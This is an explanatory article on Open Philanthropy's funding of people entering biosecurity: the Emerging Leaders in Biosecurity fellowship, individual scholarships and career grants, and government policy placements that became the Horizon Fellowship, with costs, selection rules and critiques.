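# Open Philanthropy's funding of the biosecurity workforce: the Emerging Leaders fellowship, career grants and government placements

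## Open Philanthropy, catastrophic pandemics and the Emerging Leaders fellowship

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organisation that looks for cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), though Good Ventures continued to fund most of its grants. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, saying it wanted to advise more donors, and turned its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a press release that day, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

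Biosecurity is one of Open Philanthropy's older causes. It covers work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. By early 2026 the organisation had made more than 140 biosecurity grants, totalling over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Some of the money has gone to equipment, such as cheap respiratory protection for essential workers and far-ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and some to policy, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

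The programme focuses on larger disasters than ordinary public health does, which specialists call global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). Monica Schoch-Spana, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and her colleagues defined GCBRs as events that lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" which governments and the private sector together could not control. An engineered pathogen, a bioweapons programme or a natural pandemic could each qualify. Covid-19 is the usual comparison. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to guard against such events, puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at around fifteen million and treats that toll as modest compared with what might come.

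Since 2016, Open Philanthropy has tried to increase the number of people who work on catastrophic pandemics, because it believed biosecurity lacked capable people more than money. It first paid for a part-time fellowship, and later for scholarships and career grants to individuals and for placements in Washington.

### From the Defense Department to Open Philanthropy

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) is a one-year fellowship for people early in their careers, who keep their jobs while they take part. The Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998, runs the fellowship. The Center belonged to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) until it moved to Johns Hopkins University around the start of 2017.

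The Center launched ELBI in 2012 with money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense. In the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Class of 2015 Yearbook* (2015), the Center's leaders wrote that the program strengthened the Department's own biosecurity workforce and gave it contacts with outside experts and ties to allied countries. That year's 28 fellows came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They visited the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon in the spring, and toured Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, in the autumn.

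Most of the 2016 fellows worked for the American government or its contractors. Of the 28 fellows the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) named that February, thirteen worked directly for federal agencies, including three at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Another five worked for contractors attached to such agencies.

The Department did not plan to renew its support in 2016, for reasons that Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to ELBI's quality, and it was unclear whether it would resume funding later. In October 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,744,000 to continue the fellowship for three years and do more for its alumni. ELBI had lost its only large funder and would probably have shrunk or stopped without a new one, so the grant deserves much of the credit for the workshops of the next three years, though not necessarily for the fellows' later careers.

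### Three reasons for the grant

Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant's public page, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, that it saw the lack of a "leadership pipeline" as a significant gap and expected ELBI to help fill it in three ways.

ELBI was meant to bring young people trained in relevant subjects into the field and to give further training to those who had just started. This reflected a belief that a small pool of experts would limit the field's growth. A molecular biologist may know a great deal about viruses but nothing about how a health department prepares for an attack with one. A year of briefings and introductions shows her what the jobs are and who does them. However, the fellowship reaches people rather late. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* points out that ELBI draws on people who have already shown an interest in biosecurity, while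 most students who use the tools of biotechnology may never take a course on it.

Open Philanthropy also thought that the branches of biosecurity worked in isolation from one another, although the hard problems needed several of them at once. The fellowship was meant to fix this by bringing together people from different branches so that they could become friends and colleagues. The class of 2017, the first that Open Philanthropy funded, included a deputy to NASA's planetary protection officer, an FBI agent who had helped to lead evidence teams at Ground Zero, a Los Angeles County emergency planner and a specialist in animal infection control. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Class of 2017 Yearbook* (2017), the Center's directors reported that members of the class had already collaborated on publications. This is modest evidence that the fellowship was working as intended,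 since these people might otherwise not have met.

The remaining aim was to improve decisions in the US government. In the near term, fellows would bring new ideas to agency staff. In the longer term, some would reach senior posts with more expertise and contacts than they would otherwise have had. The case of Michelle Rozo, a 2018 fellow, shows how the fellowship could help and why its effect is hard to measure. During her ELBI year she worked in Senator Bob Casey's office on renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a main US law on health emergencies, and a network of specialists would be useful to an aide doing that work. But a different fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had placed her in the Senate, so ELBI could at most make her better at a job she already had.

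### A fellowship year

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Class of 2018 Yearbook* (2018) describes that year's programme, which gives a fair picture of what fellows do. In March the fellows spent three days in Washington, where staff of the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy briefed them at the White House. They also visited the health department's preparedness office and, at dinner, heard from Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In July fellows and alumni presented their work to one another at a two-day symposium. In September the class went to Oxford for four days of talks on deliberate outbreaks, potential pandemic pathogens and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They toured the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore and ended with a tabletop exercise,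 a simulated crisis in which participants talk through their decisions.

The meetings total nine days, the same as in 2017. Open Philanthropy funded the summer symposium, which was new that year. The Center also added seminars that people could follow online.

After their fellowship year, alumni come back to the symposium, meet for drinks in Washington and compete for places in a delegation to the Convention's annual meeting in Geneva. The delegation had four people in 2017 and six in 2018. In 2017 alumni also hosted tours of the company Ginkgo Bioworks and George Church's genetics laboratory at Harvard for the new class. By the end of 2025 the Center counted more than 330 alumni. The fellowship's format has changed little and consists of three workshops of several days each, with other meetings in between.

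### Who applies and who gets in

Applicants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* need a master's degree or a doctorate, a current place on a doctoral programme, or at least three years' professional experience in a related field. They submit a personal statement, a 1,000-word essay on a technical or policy issue in biosecurity, a CV, two letters of recommendation and a two-minute video. Reviewers judge the applicants' writing, records and letters, then balance the class by geography, discipline and experience. Applicants may use AI to correct their grammar, but the Center rejects anyone who uses it to write most of the essay.

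In October 2016 the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) described fellows and alumni from the same four countries as in 2015. In 2022 the Center opened the fellowship to nearly all countries. Today it excludes only people from countries under US embargo or sanctions.

The Center gave the number of applicants in its announcement for that year, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2022), and in its notices of the same title in January 2023, December 2023, January 2025 and December 2025. Where it gave only a minimum, the acceptance rate below is a maximum.

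| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 228 | 13.2% |
| 2023 | 31 | more than 227 | at most 13.7% |
| 2024 | 30 | about 350 | about 8.6% |
| 2025 | 31 | more than 300 | at most 10.3% |
| 2026 | 25 | more than 270 | at most 9.3% |

The Center was to choose the class of 2027 by the end of December 2026 and had not announced it by 5 December.

The Center turned down roughly 1,200 applications over these five rounds. Some came from repeat applicants, and the figures don't measure how many of those rejected were good enough. But enough people were willing to join that the number of places set the size of each class.

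The employers of the 25 fellows of 2026 break down as follows.

| Type of employer | Fellows | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| US government and its laboratories | 6 | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; State Department; the health department's preparedness office; National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology; National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility; MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| Other governments and international bodies | 6 | European Commission (2); UK Home Office; UK Cabinet Office; World Health Organization; Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations |
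| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 | RAND; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; SecureBio; Council on Strategic Risks; Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund; GovAI; the Center for Health Security itself |
| Universities | 5 | Cambridge (2); MIT; Johns Hopkins School of Medicine; National University of Medical Sciences, Pakistan |
| Industry | 1 | RTX BBN Technologies |

A few of these classifications are debatable. MIT manages Lincoln Laboratory, but the Defense Department uses it as a research laboratory, and the fellow from the biotechnology commission also has a post at George Mason University. Still, the shift since 2016 is clear under any reasonable classification. That year, 18 of 28 fellows worked for the federal government or for a contractor attached to it. In 2026, at most seven of 25 did, even counting the one defence company. British and European officials have taken some of the places,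 and think tank staff have taken more. If the 2016 grant was partly meant to improve decisions in Washington, ELBI now pursues that aim less directly and spreads its effort over more capitals.

At least eight of the 25 people on the list were already in the field, working for organizations that focus mainly on disease outbreaks or biological threats, including SecureBio, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and the Center itself. ELBI gave them further training and more contacts. The 2018 fellows included more obvious newcomers, such as a consultant to life-science companies whose long-term goal was to develop biological technology for space travel and ecosystem repair.

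### What a place cost, and the later grants

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $2,744,000 was expected to fund three years of classes of about 28 fellows, or about $32,700 for each of the 84 places. The true cost per place was somewhat lower, because the grant also paid for the alumni network, but it was still a lot of money for nine days of meetings. Fellows draw no salary from the programme, and the money has to cover travel, lodging, events and the staff who read the applications and arrange the visits.

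In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Center a separate $16 million over three years, mostly unrestricted, which it expected to raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. When both grants were ending, it replaced them with one. Its page for the September 2019 grant, also headed *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, lists $20,192,755 over three years for the Center's work on biosecurity and catastrophic risks, including ELBI. Open Philanthropy published no separate figure for the fellowship. It raised the total in July 2022 from the original $19,500,000, which appears in the entry in Good Ventures' *CHS*.

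In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center a further $10 million over three years, half the annual rate of the previous grant. It described the grant's purpose as biosecurity work and the reduction of catastrophic pandemic risk, and did not mention ELBI. Yet the Center has thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting every class from 2022 to 2026. The last time, it used the funder's old name, a month after the renaming. For the class of 2024 it also thanked Effective Giving, another philanthropic organisation. The 2023 grant most likely pays for ELBI as part of the Center's general work, but neither organisation has said so in the grant's description or the class announcements. If the fellowship had continued to cost about $915,000 a year, as it did under the first grant, it would have taken around a seventh of the 2019 money and more than a quarter of the 2023 money.

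Open Philanthropy also funded much shorter fellowships. Its *BioBricks Foundation* records a 2017 grant of $152,950 for biosecurity activities at SB7.0, a synthetic biology conference in Singapore. The Center helped to organise a fellowship there for 30 young scientists and policymakers from 20 countries. The grant also paid for a panel discussion, so each place cost at most about $5,100. Open Philanthropy gave $127,600 to the Center and $42,000 to the conference's organisers for a similar fellowship at the 2018 SynBioBeta conference. Its *Science History Institute Conference Fellowships* records a later $250,000 for sending early- and mid-career professionals to a meeting on the future of biotechnology. These events reach people whose main interest is building organisms, whom ELBI's application essay tends not to reach. They can also lead participants to ELBI. Yong-Bee Lim, a doctoral student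 in biodefense, held an SB7.0 fellowship and then joined the ELBI class of 2018.

### How the funder judged ELBI's quality

In 2016 Open Philanthropy called its impression of ELBI "highly positive". It based this on the fellowship's strong reputation throughout the field, its own favourable view of the Center, and the good opinion of Jaime Yassif, its programme officer for biosecurity. It disclosed on the same page that Yassif was an alumna of the fellowship's first class, in 2012.

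These grounds overlap because Yassif's judgement counted towards both the fellowship and its host. When Open Philanthropy explained the $16 million grant a few months later, in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), it wrote that its view of the Center rested "in large part" on her good opinion, together with its own review of organisations in the field. For the larger grant, she had talked with the Center's leaders, read material they gave her and asked other experts about their work.

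ELBI's reputation is somewhat more independent evidence, but the field is so small that many of the people able to vouch for the fellowship have spoken at its workshops, sent it their students or been fellows themselves. George Mason University's *Schar School Biodefense Students Selected for Distinguished Fellowship* (2025) ranks ELBI among the most prestigious fellowships in biosecurity, while celebrating two of the university's own students who had just won places. Such prestige attracts strong applicants and helps ELBI gain access to the White House, but it is weaker evidence that the year changes the fellows.

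Yassif, a former fellow, sat on ELBI's executive steering committee in 2017, while she was still Open Philanthropy's programme officer. The committee is a group of senior figures who advise the programme. She had not been a member in 2015. In the 2018 yearbook, the Center listed her as a committee member and a former Open Philanthropy programme officer. Officials of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had earlier sat on the committee when the Agency funded the programme.

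Andrew Snyder-Beattie was an ELBI fellow in 2018, when he was director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy's first grant paid for that class. A year later he was the investigator, the staff member responsible for examining a grant, on the $20 million award that renewed ELBI's funding. Open Philanthropy named him in that role on the 2019 page but did not mention his fellowship there, although the 2016 page had mentioned Yassif's. He now heads the biosecurity programme, and Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* does list him as an ELBI alumnus.

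None of this amounts to misconduct. Former fellows attended the sessions and know which were useful, so a funder that barred them from judging ELBI would lose some of its best-informed judges. But alumni also gained contacts and standing from the programme, and those who got little from it or later left biosecurity are unlikely to work for a biosecurity funder. The opinions Open Philanthropy heard from alumni on its staff were therefore likely to be favourable.

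The evidence indicates that informed people valued the fellowship and that a competent organisation ran it, but it cannot settle how much ELBI changed what the fellows went on to do. The Center picks people who are already doing well, and most of them would have had good careers anyway. A better test would compare the fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy cited no such comparison on the 2016 or the 2019 page. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less illuminating where the final goal, such as a lower risk of catastrophe from bioterrorism, is so hard to measure, and that it then relies more on qualitative comparison. That is fair for the final goal, but it is much easier to find out where a rejected applicant from 2022 works today.

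## Scholarships and career grants for individuals

Grants to individuals help people enter biosecurity, or enter it sooner, by paying for things like a degree, rent during an unpaid internship or a few months of research. Unlike ELBI fellows, who fit the program around a job, recipients don't join a class, and the grant may determine how they spend their working days for several years. The funder therefore takes a larger risk on each recipient than on each fellow.

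Open Philanthropy made its first awards of this kind in May 2018. According to its *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, it recommended about $570,000 over three years for five people, a mix of interns, master's students and doctoral students. That total includes $55,000 added in October. The average is about $114,000 a person, three and a half times what a place on ELBI cost. Probably few of the five received close to the average, since an intern may need one summer's rent and a doctoral student three years of fees.

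### Zabel's doubts

Claire Zabel, a programme officer who then spent about half her time on biosecurity, investigated the 2018 award. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) described it to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The award was meant to help people who broadly shared Open Philanthropy's view of biosecurity enter the field more easily and quickly, with less financial pressure. She said that Open Philanthropy had accepted six applicants and that one was still deciding, which probably explains why the published number is five.

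Zabel was happy with what the recipients were doing but had not decided whether to repeat the programme. She was unsure how much a lack of money held people back, and she worried about "over-pushing a career path that we don't yet understand very well". A student may reasonably take a scholarship from a large donor as a sign that the degree leads somewhere useful. If the donor is wrong, everyone who followed that sign loses years. Zabel wanted people to explore, and expected the advice to change. Her one tentative suggestion was to start in science, because people had told her that moving from technical work into policy is easier than the reverse.

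### The rules in 2022

Open Philanthropy repeated the programme. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships* sets out the rules of the last round, which closed on 11 October 2022. Scholarships for a master's degree or doctorate covered tuition and included a stipend for living costs and travel. The degree did not have to concern catastrophic pandemics if the applicant could explain how it would lead to work on them. Students already enrolled could also apply, but had to make a compelling case that extra money would help them do relevant work.

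The scholarships also paid for projects outside a degree. Earlier recipients had interned at think tanks, spent summers in academic laboratories or done independent research that might help in starting a new biosecurity organisation.

Applicants wrote up to 500 words about their plan and its place in their career, and up to another 500 about their motives and their views on global catastrophic risks. They also submitted a CV, a transcript and, if they wanted money for a project, a half-page budget. People in any country could apply, though Open Philanthropy might decline an award that local law made difficult. It reserved the right to consult outside advisers and expected to answer within six weeks.

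Open Philanthropy set no minimum or maximum number of awards, though it guessed that the number would be small. Applicants therefore only had to convince the funder that they were good enough, whereas ELBI can turn away a good candidate because its class is full.

Letting applicants propose their own route partly addressed Zabel's worry. But Open Philanthropy named one degree as an example of what it wanted to support, the Johns Hopkins doctoral track in health security, whose students work with the Center for Health Security. Applicants could have read this as a hint to choose an institution that Open Philanthropy already funded heavily.

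### Interest in the very long-run future

Open Philanthropy aimed the 2022 scholarships mainly at people whose chief interest was global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), specifically their effect on the "very long-run future". This reflects longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to future generations when deciding what to do now. For a longtermist, much of the harm from a pandemic that destroyed civilisation would be the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

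Open Philanthropy was mainly looking for people who feared an engineered pathogen that could end civilisation, rather than people who hoped to prevent another Covid. Virologists with either motive might do the same job in early outbreak detection for the same employer.

One argument for such a preference is that the grants were flexible and a funder can't supervise a career for decades, so someone who cares most about ordinary outbreaks has good reason to move to influenza or malaria work when a better post comes up. Zabel also argued that people who deal with everyday problems may overlook measures that help only in the worst emergencies, such as certain antiviral drugs.

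But motives are hard to check. A candidate who knows the funder's outlook can write a suitable personal statement, while an experienced outsider may not know which words to use. Many of the measures Open Philanthropy wanted, including better respirators and early detection, would also help in a less severe pandemic, and an engineer can make a good mask without any view on distant generations. The criterion therefore makes much more sense for people who will choose which dangers to study than for people who will build or distribute equipment.

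### What the awards came to

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have both published totals for these awards, and the figures often differ. Some were estimates, because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain, and the two organisations later revised several of them. The 2019–2020 awards have three different totals, and the 2021 awards have two.

Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)* and *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs* are both dated January 2022 and have almost the same stated purpose, but one total is about two and a half times the other. They may be separate awards, or the smaller may be part of the larger under the programme's older name. The January 2023 awards in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Fellowships* are distinct from the undated support for individuals, because Open Philanthropy listed them side by side.

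| Award | Total | Listed by | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | about $570,000 | Open Philanthropy | Five people, three years |
| 2019–2020 | $1,357,237; $1,394,530; $1,402,330 | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy | Count once |
| 2021 | $2,144,789; $2,260,869 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures | Count once |
| January 2022, scholarships | $2,426,491 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures | Count once |
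| January 2022, early-career funding | $985,926 | Good Ventures | May overlap with the scholarships |
| November 2022 | $352,312 | Open Philanthropy | Separate |
| January 2023, fellowships | $520,252 | Open Philanthropy | Separate |
| Undated, individuals | $554,910; $540,285 | Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy | Count once |

The awards total between $7.9 million and $8.1 million, or up to about $9.1 million if the doubtful $985,926 is included. Either total is roughly 3% of what the funder had given to biosecurity by early 2026.

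The November 2022 total was only about a seventh of the larger January one, even though the rules set no cap. Perhaps few applicants were strong enough, or the successful ones wanted funding for cheaper activities. Some may also have applied to Open Philanthropy's general programme for people who wanted to improve the long-term future. The published totals for those two rounds don't include numbers of applicants or recipients, so they don't show the reason for the difference.

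### Career development and transition funding

That general programme soon absorbed the scholarships. Open Philanthropy had launched it in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. It later renamed the programme career development and transition funding, opened it explicitly to people later in their careers, and told would-be biosecurity scholars to apply there. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described the change as recent in December 2023.

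The present terms, in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, are broader than the old ones. The programme pays for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral work, professional certificates and periods spent exploring a new career. People in any country and at any stage can apply at any time, with two statements of at most 250 words each. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks and sometimes holds a short interview. In May 2026 it began several weeks of evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that runs similar grants, but kept the final decision.

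An applicant's career must plausibly help to reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. This wording now covers someone worried about a catastrophic pandemic for the sake of people alive today. Coefficient Giving is still particularly interested in people who have thought deeply about catastrophic risk, the long-term future or both.

Open Philanthropy also tries to pay only where its money would make a difference. It may turn down a promising person who has equivalent support from elsewhere, and it requires recipients to report other income, which may change the size or length of their grants. This sensibly guards against paying for a degree that a university would have funded anyway. However, a person who can't afford one route into biosecurity may find another, so the rule doesn't show how many recipients would have reached the field without help.

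Biosecurity applicants now share the programme with a larger group, people who want to work on risks from AI. Coefficient Giving gives nine examples of people it might fund, including four in AI risk and two in biosecurity. One of the two biosecurity examples is a computational biologist who spends four months learning how DNA orders are screened. The other is someone who wants to take an unpaid internship at a biosecurity think tank.

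The programme remains the funder's main source of support for individuals without a project. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving called for proposals to prevent engineered biological threats or improve the response to them, with expressions of interest of up to 500 words due by 11 May. It directed people who wanted to move into biosecurity but had no specific project to career development and transition funding. It also announced that its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. By contrast, Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a total of $7,486,651 in career grants from 2022 to 2025, across all catastrophic risks.

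In April 2025, the total in Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* was $6,725,013, for grants up to 2024. Neither organisation separated biosecurity from AI in the April and June totals, so adding them to the scholarships would not give the funder's spending on biosecurity careers.

### What became of the recipients

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who heads the biosecurity programme, told the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that the career transition grants had been "very successful" and that some of the field's top people had come in that way. Rob Wiblin recorded the interview on 12 August 2025. Snyder-Beattie is well placed to know, but he was also the investigator on the 2019–2020 and 2021 scholarship awards, and he made the remark while urging listeners to apply for grants and jobs. He gave no names or success rate, so it is unclear how many recipients stayed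 in the field.

Coefficient Giving has published short accounts of four people who received career development grants. All four had sought money to work on AI safety or AI governance, and three still work on AI. The fourth, Bryce Cai, ended up at a biosecurity organisation without planning to. Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and helped to found a company that made computational biology tools easier to use. His grant was to support him for three to six months while he moved into technical AI safety. During that time SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological threats, offered him an internship. He developed a test of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him full-time.

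Cai estimated that without the grant, his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. This is unusually direct evidence that the grant made a difference, although it rests on his own guess. It suggests that the grant brought a capable person into the field sooner, which can be good value for a few months' living costs, but not that he would otherwise have stayed away. His experience also supports Zabel's wish to let people explore, since the most useful opening appeared after he had started.

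The funder picked these four and had every reason to choose people who had done well. They are examples of what a successful grant can look like, but readers can't infer from them how common success is. A member of the team that runs the programme has publicly guessed that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year. A count of where past recipients work, with biosecurity separated from AI, would be much better evidence of how often recipients succeed.

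### Could one donor steer the field?

In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, questioned the effect of Open Philanthropy's money on the whole field in her article *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* She pointed out that biosecurity covers everything from natural disease and laboratory accidents to deliberate attacks, and that worldwide catastrophes are among the least likely of these events. Yet large grants for work on such catastrophes were taking up much of the time of the field's experienced researchers. Lentzos feared that this could permanently change how specialists think, what they study and which policies they recommend. Open Philanthropy had also gained its influence faster than scholars could examine it.

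In 2018, Zabel reported that the Center for Health Security's journal had run a special issue on GCBRs and that many people had submitted articles, which she took as a sign of growing interest. However, Open Philanthropy partly funded the Center at the time, which may have helped create that interest. Zabel also acknowledged that some people in the field worried that work on GCBRs would distract from people who were suffering now, and she called this worry reasonable.

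Defenders of the funder accept that a global catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, but argue that the harm would be so great that even a small probability justifies a lot of work. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% within our lifetimes, and if he is even roughly right, a few hundred specialists would be too few. Lentzos doubts the premise, and has argued elsewhere that terrorists are unlikely to want weapons that could cause such a catastrophe and that even experts find it hard to make pathogens more dangerous. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals rests partly on the fear that AI will lower those technical barriers, which would weaken only her point about skill.

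Another reply is that Open Philanthropy is correcting an imbalance. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Christian Ruhl's guide for donors, argues that governments and traditional donors spend billions on public health but neglect the most destructive threats. The argument is plausible, though Ruhl has since joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. Defenders add that governments steer research too, and that elections give them little reason to think about future generations. That is true, but voters can't remove a foundation as they can a government, so Lentzos's call for more outside scrutiny holds even if she is wrong about the risks.

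Her criticism applies less to scholarships and career grants, which can add people to the field, than to grants that draw established researchers away from other subjects. These awards are also much smaller than Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center. But the long-run-future criterion made the steering problem worse in one respect, because Open Philanthropy chose newcomers partly for sharing its view of which risks matter most, and such people are less likely to tell a funder that its priorities are wrong.

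## Placing biosecurity specialists in government and policy work

Open Philanthropy has also paid for specialists to work full-time for about a year in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. Scientists often struggle to get a first policy job because managers prefer candidates who already know how policy works. If a donor pays the salary, the host can try a newcomer at little risk, and the newcomer gains policy experience. This arrangement is more controversial than a scholarship because a private funder is paying someone to do public work.

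### The Technology Policy Fellowship

Open Philanthropy opened its own placement programme, the Technology Policy Fellowship, to applicants in 2021. It said on an effective altruism forum that it wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its longtermist priorities, especially in AI and biosecurity.

Applicants chose between executive agencies, Congress and think tanks. Most needed several years' professional experience, but recent graduates could become junior fellows at think tanks. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* required applicants in the 2023 round to send a CV, short answers and an essay of up to 500 words, plus a writing sample if they were applying to think tanks. Applicants needed the right to work in the United States but no policy experience. Some agency posts also required a security clearance that non-citizens might not be able to get.

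In the first round, Open Philanthropy gave future agency and think tank fellows eight weeks of part-time training, about seven hours a week, so that they could keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They then had two months to find a host. Open Philanthropy introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but hosts decided whom to accept, and anyone who found no host had to leave the programme. Congressional fellows trained full-time in Washington for three weeks and had another three to find an office. All 15 finalists in the first round found a placement.

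Placements lasted six months for junior fellows and a year for the rest, with the possibility of a second term. In the 2023 round, the standard stipend was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for others, plus $15,000 a year for health care and up to $6,000 for moving and training.

The 2022 class cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $191,000 per fellow. That is almost six times the cost of a place on ELBI, but it paid for months of full-time work. The total includes grants to some hosts and the programme's running costs. If pay in 2022 was similar to pay in 2023, at least a third of the money was spent on something other than the fellows' first-year pay and allowances.

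### Where the biosecurity fellows went

Open Philanthropy listed ten AI fellows and five biosecurity fellows in the 2022 class. The biosecurity fellows were as follows.

| Fellow | Host | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Center for Health Security | Health policy at the National Academies; health security research at Georgetown |
| Jassi Pannu | Center for Health Security | Medicine at Stanford; biotechnology policy at the Council on Strategic Risks |
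| Shayna Korol | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Health journalism and research |
| Jess Rogers | Defense Department, policy office | Law and policy on nuclear and biological arms control |
| Katarina Watney | Health department, emergency coordination office | Nuclear, biological and chemical threat reduction |

Three of the five fellows went to think tanks, two went to agencies and none went to Congress. Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to lack policy experience, but at least four of these five had already worked on health security or biological threats. Korol was the clearest newcomer. For the others, the fellowship was a move within the field, perhaps to a more useful post.

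The routes also overlap. Pannu was in ELBI's class of 2022 while she worked at the Center that runs it, so Open Philanthropy was supporting her through two programmes at once. In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security admitted Genevieve Rogers, who already held a biosecurity placement in a Defense Department health office. Adding up each programme's participants would therefore overstate how many people Open Philanthropy has helped.

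Watney's placement is the best evidence of practical benefit. Before she joined the health department, she had been planning training in nuclear threat reduction at a non-profit. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), the fellowship's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said that one fellow had helped run the department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. Watney was the only member of the 2022 class at the department, so Zwetsloot was probably describing her. The work dealt with an existing pandemic rather than a future catastrophe, but a government distributing tests in a worse outbreak would need people who had done it before.

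### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Zwetsloot thought of the fellowship while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He saw good technical candidates lose out because they had never worked in policy. He had no non-profit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project for a trial. After one round he founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the work and renamed it the Horizon Fellowship. Open Philanthropy had advertised the 2023 round under its own name, and Horizon trained fellows that year. Open Philanthropy has since closed its programme and refers people to its career development grants.

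Horizon began with a great deal of money from the same source. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* lists $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The seed funding may be the money that paid for the 2022 class, since the two amounts are nearly equal. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so the 2023 donation alone would have covered more than four years at that rate. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of donors to last, and it had already found others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

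Horizon's fellowship grew from 15 people in 2022 to 27 in 2025, its largest class up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In the announcement reposted as Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon counted more than 85 fellows and alumni, and a year later it counted more than 100. These totals include people working on AI, biotechnology and other technologies. A third of the 2022 class worked on biosecurity, but that share may have fallen as interest in AI grew. In 2026 Horizon also offered experienced professionals a faster route into agencies, focused on AI.

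Brian O'Neil, a recent biosecurity fellow, worked at several biotechnology start-ups before taking a master's degree in biological threats. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* reports that he would start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch. He is much closer than most of the 2022 group to the programme's intended fellow, a technical worker with little policy experience.

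Applications for the 2027 round closed on 30 August 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. Applicants now also do a paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November and start training in January. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the fellowship attracted people who wouldn't later accept a government salary, and the higher rates increase that risk.

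Nearly all Horizon alumni seem to stay in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, puts the share at 100% of those who had finished. Horizon's announcement for 2027 puts it at over 90%, but that figure covers only full-time roles, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean a decline. Both figures include policy jobs outside government, such as at think tanks. Horizon selects people who want careers in public service, so many would probably have stayed in policy anyway. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed several fellows, who all said the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

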